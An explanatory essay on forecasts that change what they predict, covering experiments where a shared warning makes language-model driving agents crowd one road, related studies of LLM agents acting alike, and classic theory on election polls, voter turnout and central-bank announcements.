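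The effect also depended on the warning's wording. A more emphatic warning raised the average to nearly 100 minutes. One paraphrase had the same effect as the original, while another led to a milder jam, with an average of 83 minutes.

### Other models and more reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues count a run as frozen if the busier road carries at least 75% of drivers on average, no more than 20% of drivers change roads each day, and the same road stays busier for at least ten days in a row. The table gives averages over five runs with each broadcast.

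| Model | Tip | Tip and warning | Frozen with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 65.2 min | 94.0 min | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 66.9 min | 70.0 min | none |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 min | 74.7 min | none |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 min | 78.4 min | none |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (its default) | 92.4 min | 89.5 min | 5 of 5 |
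| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 min | 88.0 min | none |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 min | 83.3 min | none |

Claude and Gemini never froze, but they did not do well. Only about a quarter of their agents followed the bare tip, and the warning cut that share to 13%. The time lost rose by only a few minutes. The warning strengthened the agents' lean towards one choice, which added to the lost time, but it also made their response vary less from day to day, which partly offset the increase. Three of the five Claude runs missed the definition of frozen only because slightly more than 20% of the agents changed roads each day.

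Reasoning weakened the effect in GPT-5.4-mini but did not remove it, and the warning was more harmful at medium reasoning effort than at low. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, froze at its default setting in all ten runs, including the five with only the tip. In one of the tip-only runs, 88% of Luna's stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. Luna seems to have inferred the warning's content without being given it.

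Every prompt asked the agents to think about how other drivers would react, so the experiments may overstate how often agents would do this unprompted. Ezaki and colleagues also did not test groups that mixed models, which might have behaved less uniformly.

### Warning only some of the agents

Trips were shorter on average when a minority of agents were warned than when all or none were. Ezaki and colleagues varied how many agents in groups of 20 were warned and gave the rest the previous day's travel times. The average trip took 71 minutes with no warned agents, 65 with five, 69 with ten, 80 with fifteen and 95 with twenty.

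The two messages push in opposite directions. About 69.5% of agents who see yesterday's times choose the previously emptier road, compared with only 3.8% of those who see the warning. If each group keeps its usual response, a warned share x balances the roads when

0.695(1 − x) + 0.038x = 0.5

which gives x ≈ 0.30. In groups of 50, the best result came with 12 warned agents, close to this estimate. Their average trip was 63.5 minutes, though, instead of the 60.2 that the calculation predicts, because the agents' responses still varied from day to day.

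The assistant sent different messages to identical agents, which created some of the variety that Geiger and colleagues' theorem for large crowds requires. But it could only find the right mix of messages with information about how this model reacts to each one. The same mix might have no effect on GPT-6 Luna, which avoids the emptier road even without a warning.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people online to play in twelve groups of 20 for 40 days, with a bonus for short trips. The six groups that saw the previous day's travel times averaged 62.0 minutes, and the six that saw the tip with the warning averaged 61.8. Both are about what a group would average if everyone chose by coin toss. GPT groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the tip.

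People responded to the warning in different ways. Of the 119 who answered a question about it, 38 said they usually took the faster-looking road, and 47 said they took the other one because they expected others to switch. Most kept to their habits throughout the game, and the opposing habits roughly cancelled out, so 51% took the recommended road on average. These differences could plausibly explain the balance, although the experiment didn't isolate their effect. The instructions for people also left out the request to anticipate others' reactions.

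Another 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents in 24 groups, all of which received the warning. The people knew that some players were AI-controlled, but not how many. The first and last rows below come from the separate all-human and all-agent groups.

| Agents and people | People on the recommended road | People's trip | Agents' trip | Everyone's trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 20 | 51% | 61.8 min | – | 61.8 min |
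| 5 and 15 | 65% | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 and 10 | 83% | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 15 and 5 | 91% | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |
| 20 and 0 | – | – | about 96 min | about 96 min |

The people could balance the roads when there were five agents, but not when there were fifteen. If all fifteen agents take one road and all five people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40. The results were close to this, so the people were already doing nearly all they could to even out the traffic.

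People learned this during the game. In the groups with fifteen agents, the share of people on the recommended road rose from 62% in the first few days to 95% in the last ten. They were probably responding to their own travel times, because they had little idea how many of the players were agents. On average they guessed 63% when the true share was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%.

In all eight sets of groups that Ezaki and colleagues compared, traffic was more uneven with fifteen agents than with five. If the sets were independent, this would happen by chance once in 256 times. But some sets drew on people recruited at the same time, and a stricter test that allows for this cannot rule out chance. The detailed pattern is still convincing, because the agents' stubbornness and the road formula together predict the travel times well.

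### Who pays when people delegate

Suppose each agent drives for a client. In a group with fifteen agents, the clients would spend 80 minutes on the road while people who chose for themselves spent 44. A client who took back control and switched roads would need

20 + 80 × 6/20 = 44 minutes

and save 36 minutes a day. If five clients did this, the roads would balance and everyone would need 60 minutes.

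The clients might not notice their disadvantage, because they would see their own long trips and a sensible-sounding explanation from the agent, but not their neighbours' trips. The group's average of 71 minutes would also hide the gap, so Ezaki and colleagues recommend reporting outcomes separately for people and agents. They add that their experiment measures outcomes within a game, and that whether clients would really lose out needs a separate test.

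When the people took the empty road, they helped the agents too, because they kept the crowded road from getting even slower. The agents did better than in groups without people. They lost time because of their own choices, which depended on a model and a warning that their clients had not created. A traffic authority could add such a warning to prevent a rush to the emptier road.

### Copies of one model

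Copies of a language model also have trouble giving different answers in simpler tasks. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of players to answer questions such as "name a city". When matching answers earned a reward, two copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. When different answers earned the reward, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people.

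The models often explained correctly that they should pick an obscure answer, but copies of the same model tended to pick the same one. Telling a model that it was playing against its own copy made little difference. Pairs of different models matched less often, and so did copies that first listed many answers and then chose one at random. Similarly, an agent choosing between the two roads could use a random number generator. If every agent did, the average trip would be close to an hour regardless of the broadcast.

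A larger population does not solve the problem. If N drivers each choose a given road independently with probability q, their average trip is

60 + 160((q − ½)² + q(1 − q)/N)

The last term is due to chance and disappears as N grows, while the other is due to the shared lean and doesn't depend on N. For q = 0.04, the shared lean adds about 34 minutes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) derives a similar result for financial markets, where trading agents' shared errors do not average out as the number of agents grows.

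An environment that responds to agents' choices can sometimes break up a consensus among them. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), language-model shippers made extremely similar choices on the first day. Prices, capacities and ratings then responded to those choices, and whether the shippers kept choosing alike depended on how the market worked. On the two roads, only travel times changed with the agents' choices, and the warned agents ignored those times.

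The format of a message can also determine whether agents act alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents on a circle and let each move forward, move back or stay after reading a description of where the others were. GPT agents given six summary numbers gathered at one point in every run where their moves could bring them together, but they never gathered when given a histogram. Claude agents did the reverse when each move was large. These agents had no goal, so gathering was neither good nor bad, but an assistant that serves both models could not assume that one format would prevent crowding in both.

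Copies of a model don't always avoid what others are expected to choose. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), seeing what others currently recommended moved agents away from their independent judgement much more than download counts had moved people in an earlier music experiment. Reasoning models were influenced less. The tasks differed, so the comparison with people is rough.

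### The El Farol bar

In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur described a similar problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only if it isn't too full. Everyone decides independently whether to go, and if they all reason alike, the bar is either packed or empty.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four language-model agents play this game repeatedly. With four agents and two places, groups of larger models overfilled the bar in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Four agents choosing by coin toss would overfill it in 31.25% of rounds on average, because 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes send at least three agents to the bar.

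Mori and Johnson conclude that smarter agents can do worse as a group, but they acknowledge that the groups also differed in other ways, such as the personalities assigned in their prompts, which had a large effect. With three agents and one place, groups of optimists overfilled the bar 89% of the time and groups of cautious agents 25%. Agents told to do the opposite of most people still overfilled it 70% of the time, perhaps because they all made the same contrarian choice.

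Copies of one model can behave differently if they have different experiences. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let 20 GPT-4o agents walk around a grid, write their own memories and talk to their neighbours. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside, and attendance settled slightly above 12 in all ten runs. Some agents stayed outside, and in one run an agent repeatedly left to make room for others. The prompt gave the agents no task, so the result doesn't show how well they would do if each tried to maximise its own payoff. Ezaki and colleagues' agents also had different experiences, but the shared warning outweighed those differences.

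More information about others can make crowding worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Qwen 2.5, choose in each of 20 rounds whether to go to a bar or stay home. An agent that went earned 10 if at most six agents went and lost 2 if more did. An agent that stayed home earned 1. Every agent learned the previous round's attendance, and some could also see what certain other agents had done. Later rewards counted slightly less than earlier ones.

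The group's total payoff was 192 when no agent could see another's choices and 125 when every agent could see everyone's. Sending exactly six agents to the bar every time would have earned about 821. Keeping all ten at home would have earned about 128, so the agents with full information did no better than if they had all stayed home.

The results also depended on who could see whom. With the number of links held fixed, the agents did worst when they were in two close-knit clusters joined by a narrow bridge. Ilami and Heydari suggest that agents in each cluster reinforced one another's bad habits. In games where the agents' interests were better aligned, more information tended to help or make no difference. However, Ilami and Heydari tested only one model, and they told the agents in the prompt that going to the bar was usually the better choice.

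### What this means for theories of best response

The road experiment casts doubt on the expectation that users will stop believing a forecast that keeps failing. For 100 days, the warned agents kept acting as if the warning were true, so someone who controls the messages that AI agents receive might be able to keep them out of equilibrium for a long time. The experiment doesn't contradict Geiger and colleagues' theorem that accurate forecasts lead best-responding users to equilibrium, because the warning was false. Staying on the crowded road was even the best response for an agent that believed the warning.

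Theories of learning predict that this shouldn't last. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) shows that if agents update their beliefs from what they observe and learn to respond well to those beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium in the long run. The warned agents don't seem to meet these conditions. In groups of 20, they froze even when each agent could see its full history, so lack of memory isn't the whole explanation.

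Level-k theory may describe the warned agents better. A level-0 driver follows the recommendation without thinking about others. A level-1 driver expects everyone to follow it and so avoids the recommended road, and a level-2 driver expects everyone to avoid that road and so takes it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that the type of game sets the level at which language models reason, and that they don't learn from later rounds. Teo tested this on other games with Qwen 2.5 models, but the warned agents do behave like drivers who stay at level 1. More reasoning would not necessarily help. If every agent reasoned one step further, they would all take the recommended road and jam it instead. People avoided this because they didn't all reason at the same level.

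Better feedback might bring agents closer to equilibrium. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) studied agents in a repeated routing game. The agents played more steadily and closer to equilibrium when the prompt summarised past rounds, showed how much they would have gained from a better choice, and left out the other agents' choices. On the two roads, an agent could learn each evening that switching would have saved it 69 minutes. But if all 50 agents acted on this feedback the next morning, they would again be on the same road.

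An assistant therefore cannot predict AI agents' reactions from their payoffs alone. Every version of the road game had the same payoffs, yet the average trip ranged from about 62 to nearly 100 minutes depending on the message, the model and its settings. The assistant would have to measure the reaction function for the models its users rely on, and again whenever a developer updates one. A daily correction can keep up with the slow drift in diners' tastes, but a model update could change thousands of agents' reactions overnight.

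## Election polls that voters can read

Voters who read an election forecast can make it wrong by switching candidates or staying at home. In 1954 Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, asked whether a published forecast could still be right, and the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked the same about forecasts of prices. Morgenstern had concluded in 1928 that economic forecasts defeat themselves, but Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani argued that published forecasts don't have to.

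### The argument of 1954

Simon considered two ways in which voters might react. In a bandwagon effect, a candidate gains votes because people expect that candidate to win, and in an underdog effect the expected loser gains them. A simple version of the idea has a share i of voters who would choose candidate A if nobody published a forecast. If the published forecast for A is P, A's share of the vote is

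V = i + b(P − 50%)

The number b is positive for a bandwagon effect and negative for an underdog effect. Suppose i is 65% and b is −0.5. A pollster who finds 65% and keeps it secret is right, but publishing it would cut A's share to 57.5%. Publishing 57.5% instead would produce 61.25%, and each further correction would also be wrong. A forecast of 60% comes true, because it is ten points above 50% and so lowers A's share by five points, from 65% to 60%. If b is 0.5, the forecast that comes true is 80%.

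Such a forecast exists for any unbroken reaction function R, as in the canteen, even if repeated corrections would never reach it. Vote shares stay between 0% and 100%, so the gap R(P) − P can't be negative at P = 0% or positive at P = 100%. It must therefore be zero at some forecast, where R meets the diagonal. Simon used the more general Brouwer fixed-point theorem, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that for a single number it amounts to the intermediate value theorem from school calculus.

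In the drawing below, the circles show the vote share after each forecast, and the dots mark where the vote share equals the forecast. The underdog example is on the left, with its fixed point at the X.

```
A's share of the vote

       smooth reaction           reaction with a jump
100% |                     .   |                     .
 90% | o                 .     |                   .
 80% |     o           .       |                 .
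 70% |         o     .         |               .
 60% |             X           | o o o o o o .
 50% |           .     o       |           .
 40% |         .           o   |         .   o o o o o
 30% |       .                 |       .
 20% |     .                   |     .
 10% |   .                     |   .
  0% | .                       | .
     +----------------------   +----------------------
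       0%       50%      100%    0%       50%      100%
           forecast for A            forecast for A
```

On the right, A gets 60% if the forecast gives A half the vote or less, because A's supporters are worried. If the forecast is higher, too many of them assume A is safe, and A gets 40%. The circles go from above the diagonal to below it without touching it, so no forecast comes true. Every forecast is at least ten points off, and none names the right winner. Perdomo's learning algorithm can handle this jump by choosing forecasts at random, but those forecasts would be right only on average over many elections. Each one would still miss by at least ten points, so it wouldn't tell a voter who will win that election.

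An upward jump doesn't prevent an accurate forecast. Suppose each candidate is certain of 45% of the vote, and the other 10% goes to whichever candidate the forecast puts ahead. Forecasts of 55% and 45% for A would both come true, so the pollster decides who wins by choosing which one to publish.

### Prices, and what the forecaster has to know

Grunberg and Modigliani made the parallel argument for a market in which suppliers act on a published price forecast. Suppose farmers together bring 1,000 crates to market for each dollar of the price they expect, and the market price is $10 minus $1 for every 1,000 crates they bring. If they believe a forecast of $5, they bring 5,000 crates and the price is $5.

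Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, quotes Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that if a correct private prediction is possible, so is a correct public one, as long as the variables are bounded and the functions that connect them are continuous. The main difficulties of social prediction are therefore, in their view, those of private prediction.

That conclusion seems too optimistic. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster needs to know the whole reaction function, including how far people believe the forecast. Suppose the farmers expect a price halfway between the forecast and last year's price of $8. A forecast of $5 then leads them to expect $6.50, and the price falls to $3.50. Only a forecast of $4 would come true this year.

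In some markets, this problem can disappear over time. If the forecaster announces $5 every year, the price goes from $3.50 to $5.75, then to about $4.63, and approaches $5. Once last year's price is also $5, the weight farmers give the forecast no longer matters. Palacio-Vera found a similar result when enough people are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and everyone revises their expectations after each error. In that case, if a correct private forecast is possible, so is a correct public one, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it.

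*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found a more serious limit in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Can a theorem show that a forecast is possible?

In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon's proof used continuous variables illegitimately, since votes come in whole numbers. He also doubted that mathematics alone could establish facts about the world, even facts about what is possible, and thought the proof redundant because published election forecasts had already come true. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), in the same issue of *Inquiry*, argued that Simon's proof depended mainly on its assumptions about society. Simon replied to the critics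 in that issue and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). Barrow (1998), in *In short*, a letter to *Times Higher Education*, repeated the objection that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete systems like choices.

The point about whole numbers is correct but makes little practical difference. Suppose 1,000 people vote, and each person who reacts to the forecast does so at a slightly different forecast level. The reaction function then moves in steps of one vote, or 0.1 percentage points. Where it steps over the diagonal, the forecast misses by at most one vote, which is more precise than any pollster claims to be.

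But the steps are small only because voters change their minds at different levels. In the right-hand drawing, a large group changes its mind at exactly 50%, and no amount of rounding will hide the resulting jump. The theorem shows what follows if real voters' reactions are continuous, but the critics were right that only evidence can show whether they are. Geiger and colleagues' proof for large crowds derives continuity from variety in people's tastes instead of assuming it.

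### Why a clear lead can disappear

Simon took voters' reactions as given. Economists have since tried to derive them from voters' interests by treating an election as a game in which voting takes time or money.

Suppose a residents' association with 1,000 members must choose between two plans. Each member would gain $100 if their preferred plan won, and it costs them $10 to come to the meeting and vote. A coin toss decides a tie. Everyone knows that one plan has 600 supporters and the other has 400, but not which is which.

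One person's vote matters in only two situations. If the other votes are tied, it turns a coin toss into a win. If the voter's side is one vote behind, it turns a defeat into a coin toss. Either way, the chance of winning rises by half, so a member does best to vote if

½ × gain from winning × probability of a tie or of being one behind ≥ cost of voting

Here that probability has to be at least 20% for voting to be worthwhile. If it were higher, more members would vote, which would make a close result less likely, and if it were lower, fewer would vote. In equilibrium it is 20%, and members are indifferent between voting and staying home.

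Without a poll, supporters of both plans are in the same position and vote at the same rate, about 1%. On average, six votes go to the more popular plan and four to the other. The more popular plan wins about 74% of the time.

Now suppose a poll reveals that plan A has the 600 supporters. If both sides kept voting at the same rate, A would usually be ahead. B would then be one vote behind more often than A, so a vote for B would be more likely to matter. This gives B's supporters more reason to vote than before, and A's supporters less. Turnout stops changing only when the expected number of votes is the same for both sides, because a vote is worth the same to each side only at that point.

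| | No poll | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| A's supporters who vote | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| B's supporters who vote | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Expected votes for A and B | 6 and 4 | 8 and 8 |
| Chance that A wins | 74% | 50% |
| Average gain per member, after voting costs | about $55 | about $50 |

The poll eliminates A's lead and leaves members about $5 worse off each on average. Higher voting costs account for only about six cents of this, and the rest comes from the less popular plan winning more often. The economists Curtis Taylor and Huseyin Yildirim proved in 2010 that in this type of equilibrium, each side is equally likely to win if everyone knows how preferences are distributed, and the majority does better if people don't know.

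Goeree and Großer (2007), in *Welfare Reducing Polls*, also found that polls raise expected turnout but lower expected welfare, because they bring out the wrong group. The title of an earlier version, *False Consensus Voting and Welfare Reducing Polls*, refers to people's tendency to assume that others share their opinions, which is a rational inference in the model. A member who prefers plan A treats that preference as evidence about the association, and so puts the chance that A is more popular at 60%. Without a poll, this inference lowers turnout, because people who expect others to vote as they would can leave the voting to them.

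The lead doesn't always vanish completely. If voting is a greater burden for some people than for others, each additional voter on the smaller side is someone who finds it more of a burden. Take a group of three in which that burden is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full gain from winning, and everyone knows that two favour A and one favours B. B's supporter votes 42% of the time, A's supporters each vote 39% of the time, and A still wins 63% of the time. *A Theory of Voter Turnout* (Myatt, 2015) likewise found that higher turnout for the apparent underdog helps to offset the leader's expected advantage, in a model where voters are uncertain how popular the candidates are.

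In the association, the poll accurately measured what members wanted but would have been wrong as a forecast of the vote. To be right, a forecaster would have to announce a dead heat. But members who believed this forecast would be indifferent between voting and staying at home, so it would give nobody a positive reason to do what it predicts. The forecast that each diner comes at noon two times in three has the same problem.

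People who understand this also have a reason to mislead the pollster. A supporter of A who claims to support B makes A look weaker, which leads more of A's supporters to vote and keeps some of B's at home. Luxen (2020), in *Polls and Elections*, studies the incentives that the underdog effect creates for people who answer polls.

### Turnout in the laboratory

Experimenters can test this theory because they assign preferences and voting costs, so they know the equilibrium. As the theory predicts, people vote more when they expect a close race. The theory also predicts that supporters of the smaller side are more likely to vote than supporters of the larger one, but experiments don't reliably show this. David Levine and Thomas Palfrey found this effect in 2007, but several other experiments did not.

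In *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2017) studied a setting where theory predicts that polls have a strong effect. They also asked participants how they expected the election to go. Participants were more likely to vote when they predicted a larger advantage for their own side, whereas the theory predicts that a safe lead keeps them at home. Polls increased turnout among the expected majority and did not cause the welfare loss that the models predict.

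Großer and Schram (2010), in *Public Opinion Polls, Voter Turnout, and Welfare*, compared elections in which polls showed voters each candidate's level of support with elections in which polls were banned. Turnout was higher with polls, entirely because of "floating" voters, who have no lasting tie to a candidate. When the polls showed equal support, turnout was high and welfare was low. This last result fits the theory well. When the two sides are equal in number, the total gain is the same whoever wins, so whatever people spend on voting is wasted for the group as a whole.

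Polls can also help when one side is much larger. In the experiment described in *The welfare effects of public opinion polls* (2007), the larger team in lopsided electorates won more often after people received information about support, partly because members of the smaller team voted less, which also saved them the cost of voting. The minority lost out relative to the majority, but total welfare rose. If B's 400 supporters in the association had responded the same way, they would have stayed at home after the poll, and the more popular plan would have won.

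The welfare loss therefore depends on a pattern of turnout that people often don't follow. One possible reason is that people also vote for rewards other than changing the result, such as the pleasure of backing a winner or a sense of duty. These must matter a great deal in a national election. If the chance of a tie or of being one vote behind is one in ten million, and a win is worth $1,000 to a voter, the expected benefit of voting is a two-hundredth of a cent. Anyone who still votes probably has another motive, and the poll might strengthen or weaken it for reasons the model leaves out.

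### Forecasts of real elections

Evidence from outside the laboratory points more often to bandwagon effects than to underdog effects, though most of it concerns which candidate people choose rather than whether they vote. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* reports a survey experiment in which voters were told that a party was gaining or losing in the polls. People were more likely to vote for a party after learning that it was gaining, and there was some evidence that they were less likely to vote for one that was losing. The pattern was the same for large and small parties, and there was no sign of an underdog effect.

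A survey answer has no consequences for the person giving it, so results from actual ballots carry more weight. *Voters Often Opt for Candidate They Expect to Win* (Gill, 2020) describes a study of thousands of French elections with a preliminary round. Coming first in that round gave a candidate an extra boost, apparently because some voters simply wanted to be on the winning side. These voters were reacting to a real result rather than a poll, so a forecast might have a weaker effect.

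The two effects may have different psychological sources and so coexist in one electorate. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, conclude that bandwagon voting reflects mental shortcuts, while underdog voting reflects concerns about fairness. Effects in opposite directions would partly cancel out, which might help explain why researchers have found the net effect so hard to measure. Rochberg reported a review of the early evidence that found no support for claims that polls and early broadcasts of returns had a large net effect on results, but some evidence of several small effects.

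How a forecaster presents the numbers can matter as much as the numbers. Suppose a candidate is expected to get 52% of the vote, with a typical error of two points. The same information implies an 84% chance of winning, which looks like a much safer lead. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes tested such probabilities in experiments published in 2020. The forecasts made people more certain about the result, confused many, and reduced voting. In US survey data from 2016, people who were confident of a decisive result also reported lower turnout.

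This is closer to the turnout model's prediction that a lead that looks safe keeps people at home. But the survey data can't show that forecasts were the cause, because people who follow politics less closely might both misjudge the race and vote less. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses the example of a near-certain forecast that keeps the favourite's voters at home to illustrate how a forecaster rewarded for accuracy might gain by changing the result.

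An election forecaster can't learn voters' reactions the way the cafeteria assistant learned its diners' reactions, because a US presidential election happens only every four years, while the cafeteria provided a new outcome every day. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood note that the relationship between polls and results can drift over time, and that a forecasting model can be misspecified even if the polls are right. A forecaster who corrected for the underdog effect in the last election might therefore be correcting for one that no longer exists.

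The record of past forecasts also reveals an underdog effect more reliably than a bandwagon. An underdog effect that the forecaster overlooked causes an error, but a bandwagon can leave none, as in the example where forecasts of 55% and 45% both came true. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for self-fulfilling predictions, because when a prediction comes true, neither people nor machines get a signal that something may have gone wrong.

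## Central-bank announcements and bank runs: forecasts when people want to match one another

Diners and drivers do best where there are few others, so forecasting a crowd tends to make it smaller. In other situations, people want to do what others do. A shop that raises its prices much more than its rivals loses customers, and a saver who leaves money in a bank that everyone else is abandoning may lose it all. Economists call these choices strategic complements, because each person gains more from an action when others take it too. The reaction function then slopes upwards, as it does in an election with a bandwagon effect.

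Public messages have more influence when the people who hear them want to match one another. When a central bank makes an announcement about the economy, every firm that hears it knows that the other firms heard it too. So each firm also learns something about what the others will do, which it could not learn from an equally accurate private source.

### Close to the truth and close to each other

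Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, measured this extra force in a simple model. Suppose many firms are deciding how much to raise their prices. Economic conditions warrant a rise of θ, which no firm knows. Each firm i chooses a rise aᵢ and wants to be close both to θ and to the other firms. With r for the weight on matching, between 0 and 1, and ā for the average rise, its best response is

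aᵢ = (1 − r) Eᵢ(θ) + r Eᵢ(ā)

where Eᵢ is what firm i expects. All firms see the central bank's announcement y, which equals θ plus a random error. Firm i also has a private estimate xᵢ, perhaps from its own order book, with a separate error. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the announcement has precision α and each private estimate has precision β, the firm's best estimate of θ weights them accordingly:

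Eᵢ(θ) = (αy + βxᵢ) / (α + β)

To find the equilibrium, suppose every firm puts a weight w on the announcement and 1 − w on its own estimate. Private errors cancel out in a large crowd, so the average rise is wy + (1 − w)θ. Firm i doesn't know θ and has to use its best estimate instead. Its best response becomes

aᵢ = rw y + (1 − rw) Eᵢ(θ)

The private estimate enters only through Eᵢ(θ), where it has a weight of β/(α + β). In equilibrium, firm i uses the same weights as everyone else, so

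1 − w = (1 − rw) β/(α + β)

which gives

w = α / (α + (1 − r)β)

This weight equals the one justified by the announcement's precision if r is 0, and is larger if r is above 0. Morris and Shin proved that the model has no other equilibrium.

Suppose the two signals are equally precise and r is ¾. The announcement then gets 80% of the weight instead of 50%. If the central bank announces 4% and a firm's private signal is 2%, the firm's best estimate of θ is 3%. It expects the others' private signals to average 3% as well, so it expects an average rise of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3, or 3.8%. Its best response is ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 3.8, or 3.6%.

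The firm is guessing about other firms' guesses. Its own best estimate is 3%, it expects the others' best estimates to average 3.5%, and it expects them to expect an average of 3.75%. Each further level of guessing brings the figure closer to the announced 4%, because the announcement is the only information the firms know they share.

The opposite happens when people want to differ. If each firm lowered its price rise by one point for every point it expected the average to go up, an announcement as precise as each firm's private estimate would get only a third of the total weight. Firms would rely more on those estimates to avoid acting alike.

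### When a better announcement does harm

Matching is a pure contest in this model. A firm gains by being closer to the others than its rivals are, and the rivals lose the same amount. These gains and losses cancel out, so total welfare depends only on how close the firms come to θ. Their average squared error is

w²/α + (1 − w)²/β

The table shows this error for r = ¾ and a private precision of 1. The last column shows what the error would be if firms weighted both signals by their precision.

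| Precision of the announcement | Weight it deserves | Weight it gets | Average squared error | Error with deserved weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 80% | 94% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

A poor announcement makes the firms' error a third larger than silence would, although they use it rationally and know how poor it is. Morris and Shin proved that a slightly more precise announcement lowers welfare when r is above one half and

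β/α > 1 / ((2r − 1)(1 − r))

If r is one half or less, or if firms have no private information, a more precise announcement always helps.

Morris and Shin report that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones were making financial markets too volatile. In Britain, some commentators blamed flawed earnings data for unjustifiably tight credit in 1998. Errors in public figures do more damage when the average price rise is what matters, because firms' private errors cancel out but an announcement's error does not. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) likewise found that the wish to match others makes people more sensitive to public information and the economy more volatile.

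### How poor would the announcement have to be?

Many readers took the model as a case against openness. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model nearly always supports openness. The product (2r − 1)(1 − r) is zero when r is ½ or 1 and reaches its maximum of ½ × ¼ = 1/8 at r = ¾. A better announcement can therefore lower welfare only if each firm's private estimate is more than eight times as precise as the announcement. For r = 5/8 or 7/8, the estimate must be more than 10⅔ times as precise.

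Central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing data than any single firm, and Svensson cites evidence that the US Federal Reserve's forecasts have been more accurate than private ones. Svensson also found that publishing is better than publishing nothing whenever α is greater than (2r − 1)β. Since r is below 1, an announcement as precise as a private estimate always meets this condition.

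Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*. They added that when firms care almost only about matching, an announcement must be nearly as precise as a private estimate to be worth publishing. If r is 0.95, for example, it must be at least 90% as precise.

They also questioned the assumption, which Svensson had kept, that everyone's errors are independent. If firms share a mistaken conventional wisdom, their private estimates share an error, and the central bank's estimate may contain it too. In their example, two firms have r = ½ and the bank has two equally precise sources, only one of which contains the shared error. If the bank publishes its best estimate from both sources, the firms' average squared error is 0.39. Publishing only the independent source lowers this to 0.35 because it avoids repeating the firms' shared error,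 even though that source is half as precise as the combined estimate.

Svensson answered that a bank could average the firms' estimates, which would make the first source more precise. The combined estimate is then clearly better, with an error of 0.20. The result therefore depends on how strongly the bank's data reflect the conventional wisdom, which is hard to measure in practice.

Morris and colleagues also warn that the more a central bank shapes what people believe, the more it will see its own views reflected in markets. This worry seems to me harder to dismiss, because central banks watch markets to learn about the economy. If conditions in the pricing example warrant 3% and the bank announces 4%, firms raise prices by 3.8% on average. The announcement was a full point off about conditions but only 0.2 points off about prices. Anyone who judged it by what firms did would think it much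 more accurate about conditions than it was.

Whether openness helps also depends on whether matching benefits society. *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2010) reports that Michael Woodford changed the model so that everyone benefits when people act alike, and that a more precise public signal then always raises welfare. Cornand and Heinemann had earlier proposed a compromise: the central bank would publish its most precise information but, under some conditions, let it reach only some traders. This resembles the highway example, where informing half the drivers was better than informing all of them.

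### How people weigh public signals

In Cornand and Heinemann's experiment, 288 people in Strasbourg played in pairs. Each player guessed a hidden number and earned money for being close to both the number and their partner's guess. Everyone received one public hint and one equally precise private hint.

When the two goals mattered equally, players in equilibrium would have given the public hint 67% of the weight. On average, they gave it between 52% and 59% in different parts of the experiment. When only closeness to the partner counted, players could have matched perfectly by choosing the public hint, but in later rounds they still gave their private hints roughly a fifth of the weight.

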